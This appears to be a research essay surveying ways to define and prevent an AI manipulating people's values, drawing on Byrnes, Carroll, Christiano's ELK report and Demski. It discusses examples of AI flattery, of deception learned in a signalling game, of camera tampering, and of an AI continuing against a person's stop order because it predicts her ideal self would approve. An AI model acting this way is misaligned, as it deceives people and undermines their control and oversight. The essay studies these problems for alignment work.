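| Her values at each moment | The AI makes her easier to please |
| Her values at the end | Any change pays if she ends up approving |
| Her values at the start | The AI holds her to views she would have outgrown |
| The values she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and may still change her |
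| Her values at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the AI | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Her values now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays |
| One set of values that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All the values she could come to have, each of which must rate the AI at least as well as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

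Scoring the AI by her starting values removes any direct reward for changing her, but the AI may still have to change her to get what those values favour. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now rates every day at −10. The AI gains nothing from his misery itself, and his change of mind is a side effect of doing what he first wanted.

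Training language models on human ratings, a common method, resembles the objective that uses her values at the end, because people rate a reply after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may explain why such models flatter people, since a reply can earn a good rating by winning over the rater.

The strictest objective is close to Turner's non-obstruction. It allows influence only if every version of the person agrees that she is no worse off than without the AI. Bob's two selves disagree about every conspiracy theory, so the AI has to leave him alone.

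Carroll and colleagues also point out that telling a different story about the same numbers can change how we judge the AI's influence. Suppose Bob rates philosophy at −100 and, after one lesson, rates each further lesson at 100. The mathematics is identical, yet many people would now approve of the influence. This is strong evidence that no formula can separate manipulation from counsel using only ratings and the way they change. The formula must also include something else, such as how the AI changed Bob, why it did so, or whether he asked it to.

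### A teacher who doesn't care

An AI could be required not to aim at any particular change in what people want. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers an AI that gives people relevant information but is indifferent to what they end up wanting. The information may change their minds, but the AI didn't choose it to push them in a particular direction. He thinks this fits ordinary ideas about manipulation well, even though he traces those ideas to a mistaken belief in free will.

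He rejects it because of the unwelcome warning. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to discover surprising truths, especially about how to make AI safe, and get people to understand them. He doubts that brain-like AI could explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understood. An indifferent AI would produce what he calls "slop", or be incomprehensible.

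One of Sahbane and colleagues' games shows the problem on a small scale. A speaker knows which of three numbers is correct and can send a signal to a listener, who has to bet on one. The speaker usually gains when the listener bets correctly, but a tenth of the time it can gain more by misleading him. Without any safeguard, it learned to deceive him then. When the researchers cut the path from the signal to the listener's bet, the speaker stopped deceiving him. But every signal was now equally good for the speaker, so it had no reason to tell him anything useful, and neither player learned anything.

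They had more success with a *shield*, which checks each new policy for deception and keeps it only if it passes. The speaker then learned to report the correct number every time. But the shield needed a safe policy to start from, and it checked every possible situation in a one-round game, which is impossible for a conversation.

### Understanding, permission and different listeners

A more selective kind of indifference would let the AI aim at a person's understanding but not at her decision. Suppose it can warn her in two ways that her project is dangerous. After a careful explanation, she would answer nine out of ten questions about the danger correctly and have a 60% chance of stopping the project. After a frightening story, she would answer seven correctly and have a 95% chance of stopping. An AI scored on her decision would tell the story, while one scored on her answers would give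 the explanation, because her decision would not affect its score.

This is a good answer to Byrnes's objection, because a teacher can work hard at being understood without caring what the pupil does next. It is also the easiest answer to formalize. Designers would keep the path from her understanding to the AI's reward and cut the path from her decision, then use Ward and colleagues' test to check whether the AI still explains when her decision is certain. Its main weakness is the choice of questions used to test her understanding. If they cover only the project's dangers, the AI has no reason to teach her its benefits, and if a conspiracy theorist writes them, the pupils who best absorb his theory will score highest. Someone also has to decide which subjects deserve a warning, since an AI that is indifferent to every decision can't choose them by what is at stake. Byrnes also notes that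 beliefs and desires are entangled, so even an AI that aims only at understanding will change what she wants.

Another answer is to permit only influence that is short-sighted or that the person has requested. Short-sightedness is easy to define as a limit on how many steps ahead the AI looks. With a limit of two, the AI gains nothing by converting Bob. But an AI is rewarded for clickbait within a single step, and here a longer horizon helps because the AI can then take account of users who lose trust in it. A short horizon also prevents the kind of teaching Byrnes wants. Carroll and colleagues observe that an AI can't learn to teach a concept that takes more steps to teach than its horizon allows. Developers can also put long-term pressure on a system with short-term goals by keeping whichever versions make the most money over a year.

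Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that someone can meaningfully consent to influence by requesting it, for example by asking a recommender to get her to learn more mathematics. Such requests are easy to record, but they suit the philosophy lesson better than the unwelcome warning, which she may not have asked for. She could give a standing instruction to be told about serious dangers, but the AI would have to interpret "serious", and an AI with its own goal could interpret it too broadly.

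A third possibility, which extends Turner's example of the red and blue shoes, is to check whether the outcome depends on who the listener is. Suppose half of all listeners are cautious and half are bold. After an honest warning, 90% of the cautious listeners and 20% of the bold ones give up a risky project. Their decisions then carry about 0.4 bits of information about which group they belong to. If the AI tailors its words until 95% of each group gives up, their decisions carry no such information, which suggests that the result came from the AI and not from them.

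But strong evidence also makes people agree. Everyone leaves a building after a believable bomb warning, for example, so the test has to vary the facts as well. An AI that aims only to empty the building would give the warning even if there were no bomb, while an honest AI would not. Auditors can run the same software many times with different facts and simulated listeners, so the test could work for measurement if the simulated listeners respond as real people would. It would be riskier as a training objective, because mutual information doesn't depend on whether people get what they want. An AI could score well by persuading cautious people to take risks and bold people to give up.

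Some manipulation also depends heavily on the listener. A romance scam may work on lonely people and fail on everyone else, so its results carry a lot of information about the listener. To detect this kind of manipulation, auditors would have to vary what listeners care about while keeping their loneliness the same, which is hard because loneliness is part of why they care about being loved.

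## Judging influence by what the person would endorse

We could judge an AI's influence by asking the person whether she accepts it, rather than by examining the AI. She wouldn't need to know what the AI was aiming at, and nobody else would have to decide which values she ought to have. But her approval afterwards proves little, because she would also approve if she had been successfully brainwashed.

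A person's judgment of an influence counts for more if it comes from a version of her that the influence hasn't affected. Researchers have suggested using the judgment of the person she would be after ideal reflection, the people she would have become if the AI had acted differently, or the person she is before the AI acts.

### After unlimited thought

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers changing the baseline from what a person would value under the null policy to what she would conclude if she could think for as long as she liked, in good conditions and with nobody pushing her. Influence would then count as counsel if it moved her towards those conclusions and as manipulation if it moved her away from them.

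For example, she might give a pig's suffering a weight of 2 now but 6 after ideal reflection. If an AI's stories about pigs move her from 2 to 5, the AI has counselled her. If they move her to 12, it has manipulated her, because 12 is further from 6 than 2 is.

This baseline handles two cases where the null policy fails. The philosophy lesson is counsel if it teaches her what she would eventually have worked out alone, and the AI may shield her from the cult if she would have rejected its teachings on reflection. But the definition depends only on where she ends up. If the stories about pigs were false, they would still have moved her from 2 to 5. Designers could count her beliefs as well as her values, since her ideal self wouldn't believe the stories, but they would then have to decide how much a false belief counts against an improved value.

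Byrnes himself has several doubts, including whether ideal reflection has a definite result, and he refers readers to Joe Carlsmith's work on idealised values. The result may depend on the path she takes. Suppose she would end up at 3 if she read the economists first and at 9 if she read the moral philosophers first. An AI that moves her from 5 to 7 has then moved her towards one conclusion and away from the other, so its influence counts as both counsel and manipulation.

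Byrnes also wonders whether someone with infinite time would go crazy. If so, somebody has to decide when that person should stop and which conditions count as good, and each decision could change the result. Even a definite result might be unwelcome, since he isn't sure what share of people would arrive at true beliefs.

His readers disagreed about how serious this is. One thought that *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, would separate help from manipulation if it existed. But this reader doubted that it does, because people have many contradictory desires. Another imagined a translator who can read the minds of a busload of strangers on a short trip to Italy. They can't see the whole country in one trip, so there is no single true itinerary for the translator to discover.

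A third reader would combine all the paths of reflection that ought to count. In the example with the economists and philosophers, giving both paths equal weight would put her at 6. But this reader also held that a person's values determine which paths ought to count, so we would need to know some of those values before we could choose the paths. The reader hoped we could gradually adjust the values and the choice of paths to fit each other, with neither fixed in advance.

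Under this baseline, the person could also lose control over the AI. If she orders it to stop and it predicts that her ideal self would tell it to carry on, it has a reason to carry on. Byrnes asks whether this approach still defines manipulation or sets a different goal for AI. An AI that knew her ideal values could pursue them directly.

The comparison is easy to write down, but it depends on where a person's reflection would end, which nobody can observe because nobody has finished reflecting. Developers therefore have no correct answers to train on, and Byrnes says he has no idea what reward or training environment would give a brain-like AI this aim. One commenter proposed a more modest aim, in which AI would help people with only some factual questions while they reflect on their values, without planning for what they do with the answers. Developers could train this more easily, but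 people would still have to work out their values themselves and might reach different conclusions. The commenter regards this possible disagreement as a limit on idealising values in general, which has little to do with AI.

### The people she might have become

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, relies on reflection that people would actually carry out, one day at a time. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond and could fool its owner by tampering with the camera. Christiano and his coauthors want the AI to answer honestly when the owner asks whether the diamond is still there. They require this honesty only for questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer.

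This kind of honesty doesn't expose subtle manipulation. A person can ask the AI whether she will have eaten or been shot by tomorrow, and understand the answer. But a clever plan to change her values over five years may work in ways she can't understand, and then she can't use the AI's honest answers to tell the plan's effects from chance.

The person therefore judges only the near future. The AI considers many possible actions, each leading to a different version of her the next day. She asks questions about these versions and picks as her delegate the one she would most trust to decide for her. That delegate picks a successor in the same way, and so on. In practice, the AI predicts all these choices and takes the action the last delegate would like most. Any delegate can also hand the decision to another person or a machine if that seems wiser.

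This arrangement removes one motive for manipulation. The person who judges a possible future is not the person who lives in it, so the AI gains nothing by making the people in that future easy to please.

Small risks could still add up. If each day's choice had a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the chance of getting through a year without such a mistake would be under 3%. Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of risk because people without AI face it too. People's choices today affect who they are tomorrow, and they have to trust their future selves to choose well.

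The test could also miss one of the report's examples, in which a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement and, five years after watching it, a man decides to devote himself to making paperclips. He never notices anything wrong. The proposed remedy relies on such advertisements being rare. Before watching, the man has no strong preference about which of many advertisements he sees, and almost all the versions of him who saw a different one would dislike a future full of paperclips.

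Suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements. The man who saw the marketer's choice rates the paperclip future at 100, and the 999 versions of him who saw the others rate it at −10. If the AI consults only the man who saw the marketer's choice, showing that advertisement looks like a success. If it averages all 1,000 ratings, it gets about −9.9 and doesn't show the advertisement. The AI doesn't need to understand how the advertisement works, or even recognise it as manipulation. But the ratings need a limit, because a single version of him who rated the paperclip future at 100,000 would outweigh all the others.

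A commenter on Byrnes's post, who claimed only a rough understanding of the proposal, summarized it as one rule. The AI would take an action if and only if the person's long-term future selves, across all the actions the AI might have taken, would like that action on the whole.

This rule handles the outside persuader better than the null policy does. Christiano and colleagues don't favour the default outcome, because the default may include a manipulator. The AI has to consider both what the cult recruiter might have said and its own possible actions. If the person joins the cult in only a few of those futures, the AI has a reason to protect her. But it has to predict her about as well as the recruiter does, or at least be able to reason about what he is trying to do.

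Christiano and colleagues' proposal also handles the philosophy lesson well, because it averages only over futures that look equally good to the person now. She wants lessons, so the AI compares the courses it could teach and has no reason to pick an unusual reading list that would lead her to conclusions the students of most other courses would reject.

### Cats and dogs

The same commenter gave an example in which there is no right answer. An AI can give a person experiences that change how much she cares about cats compared with dogs. The experience at step t moves her by 1/2ᵗ towards cats or towards dogs, so earlier experiences matter more. Three experiences that all favour cats move her by 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8, and an endless series of them moves her by 1.

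If each step is equally likely to go in either direction, the eight possible sequences of three steps are equally likely. They leave her 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8 of a unit from where she started, in either direction. These changes average to zero, so her future selves taken together favour her present position, and the AI has no reason to push her either way.

The result depends on giving both directions equal weight. Suppose the AI has three ways of arranging a cat experience for every way of arranging a dog experience, and each way counts equally. The chance of moving towards cats at each step is then 3/4, and over an endless series the average step is half a unit towards cats.

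The commenter also considered a single powerful experience that moves her by 1 towards cats, with nothing to move her towards dogs. The final position now depends on how much weight the AI's possible actions receive, and on whether we average her future selves or let them vote:

| Weight on actions that lead to the experience | Shift towards cats if we average | Shift if the majority decides |
|---|---|---|
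| 10% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | Tied |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1 |

The commenter thought 50% would be a natural choice. But the experience might deserve less weight if the AI could arrange it only through a strange and complicated plan, and more if preventing it would take such a plan. The person is the same in every row, so whoever sets the weights and the voting rule decides how much she comes to care about cats. Heitzig and Potham's measure has the same difficulty, because its result depends on whether playing the piano counts as one goal or a hundred.

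Averaging can also reject unusual insights along with unusual manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people slowly go crazy in most of the atmospheres an AI might give them to breathe. Most of a person's possible future selves would then be crazy and would outvote the sane ones. Christiano and colleagues propose giving more weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to. This is reasonable for air, but it doesn't help decide whether a moral argument that appears in only one philosophy course out of a thousand is a trick or a discovery. The unwelcome warning is easier, because all her future selves can ask the honest AI whether the project is dangerous.

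The commenter admitted that a person would seem to have less power under this rule than if the AI simply served whoever she became. If she comes to love cats, the AI will still give weight to the people she might have become instead.

Christiano and colleagues say that formalizing the idea "presents a ton of complications". They leave open how to combine the views of different selves. They also don't know whether an AI could report what someone would have thought in a world that never came about, particularly when that world depends on other agents' choices.

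Training the AI to be honest is another obstacle. If developers train it on questions whose answers they can check, it may learn to say what people would believe instead of what it knows. As long as people answer those questions correctly, both ways of answering earn the same score. Ward, Rapoport and colleagues (2026) state this problem precisely using causal diagrams that include the AI's decisions, but the future-selves rule needs a solution to it.

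The commenter guessed that the rule would produce "garbage outcomes" with extremely intelligent AI if people deferred only to future humans, but that it might still be good enough if they could hand over to a trustworthy AI before that point. The commenter also recalled that Lukas Finnveden, after thinking more about the proposal, came to believe the problem was harder and the report's sketch was probably not enough.

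### What she trusts beforehand

Demski proposes that the person judge the process before it changes her. He calls a change of opinion *legitimate* if it satisfies van Fraassen's reflection principle, meaning that she would adopt her later opinion now if she learned what it would be. Heroin fails this test because learning that it would make her want more heroin gives her no reason to want it now. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Demski notes that many people avoid heroin even though they think they would enjoy it, and argues that they would avoid a manipulative AI for the same reason.

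A person can also trust the wrong process. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Demski therefore separates *endorsement*, which is what someone actually trusts, from *legitimacy*, which is what they ought to trust. Endorsement has a formula, but it is a poor target for an AI to maximise, because an AI that searched for whatever a person would endorse most strongly would probably find a flaw in their judgement. Demski suggests at most *quantilising* endorsement, which means picking at random from the better options instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

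He applies the same distinction to what an AI learns from people. Suppose an AI trusts all its future opinions, including those that people will train into it. If it predicts on Tuesday that people will tell it on Wednesday that it should have shut down at once, it shuts down on Tuesday. This AI would trust people's feedback just as much after manipulating them, even though it looks ideally obedient. If they would approve of its plan 30% of the time after an honest discussion and 95% of the time after flattery, it could flatter them and then conclude that the plan was good. An AI that discounts feedback obtained by flattery has no incentive to do this.

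To do this, the AI has to recognise illegitimate influence, and Demski doesn't expect a simple formula for that. He lists dozens of signs of good reasoning, including valid logic, assumptions that many people accept, and a chance for others to object. Another is that the speaker ideally has no agenda, but a speaker who does have one should try as hard to disprove the conclusion as to prove it. In the case of the unwelcome warning, an AI that wants the person to see the danger in her project could therefore also give her the best case that it is safe.

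Demski hopes people and AI could work together to improve a roughly correct idea of legitimacy. He warns that an AI that avoids many methods of manipulation but misses a few could still cause a catastrophe. His plan therefore needs a way to tell which approximations are safe, and he doesn't provide one. A reader objected that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict and could lead them to different conclusions, so there may be no single ideal to approach. The reader recommended giving up on guarantees and making choices that seem legitimate at each step.

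### Predicting a slow deliberation

In reply to Byrnes, Demski proposes a training method meant to work without a definition. If people have a slow way of revising their beliefs that they trust, and a fast one that they trust only where it gets good feedback, developers could train the fast process to predict the slow one.

For example, a committee might spend three months on each question. On the first day, the AI predicts that the committee will end up 70% sure of some claim, and it loses points if the committee ends up 90% sure. The AI learns from people's opinions and how they change, so nobody has to know whether the claim is true. If training succeeds, the AI can predict on the first day what people would conclude after three months.

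This is easier to train than ideal reflection because the slow process actually finishes. But developers have to choose whose deliberation to trust and how long it should last. They also have to hide the AI's predictions from the committee while it deliberates, or the AI could improve its score by persuading the members to agree with it. Demski expects the AI to avoid manipulating people because manipulation would make their feedback illegitimate, but the AI must first learn what counts as illegitimate.

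He argues that such an AI would also have some reason to accept correction. If it trusts people's feedback, blocking that feedback would only deprive it of information. It would lose this reason if it decided, rightly or wrongly, that the feedback was illegitimate.

Byrnes agreed that "legitimate" is probably a more helpful word than "not manipulative", but he thought it still described a "complex soup of desires" rather than the exact concept he was looking for. His doubt about how to give a brain-like AI such an abstract aim applies here too.

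### Asking her first

The simplest way to find out whether a person trusts a process is to ask them. One reader of Byrnes's post proposed that an AI may change someone's predictions as long as it is honest, but needs explicit consent to change their preferences. That reader would probably agree to let an AI make them enjoy salads more than burgers, but would want to be asked first.

This rule allows the AI to say that the shop is closed, and to give the philosophy lesson once the person has asked for it. It forbids the paperclip conversion unless she agrees to that too. Developers could train an AI to stay within what people have agreed to, and audit whether it did.

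Therapy shows why a record of consent isn't enough. When a patient consents, she is only predicting that she will be glad of the changes, but she can stop going if she comes to distrust the therapist. An AI could take away that protection by changing whether she wants to stop, while staying within the terms she agreed to. Asking her again at every step wouldn't necessarily help, since she might accept each small change but not their combined effect.

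The AI could also manipulate her into consenting. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Demski points out that courts may refuse to enforce a contract someone signed while drunk. A similar rule for AI would cancel any consent the AI obtained by manipulation, but applying it would again require a definition of manipulation. Developers could reduce the problem by asking for her consent in fixed words before the AI speaks to her, although she would then know less about what she was agreeing to.

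An AI can't ask her permission to warn her that her project is dangerous without revealing the danger. The reader's rule doesn't require permission if the warning changes only her predictions. But, like the stories about pigs, a vivid description of the people her project might hurt could also change her values, so the AI would have to predict that effect and ask her first.
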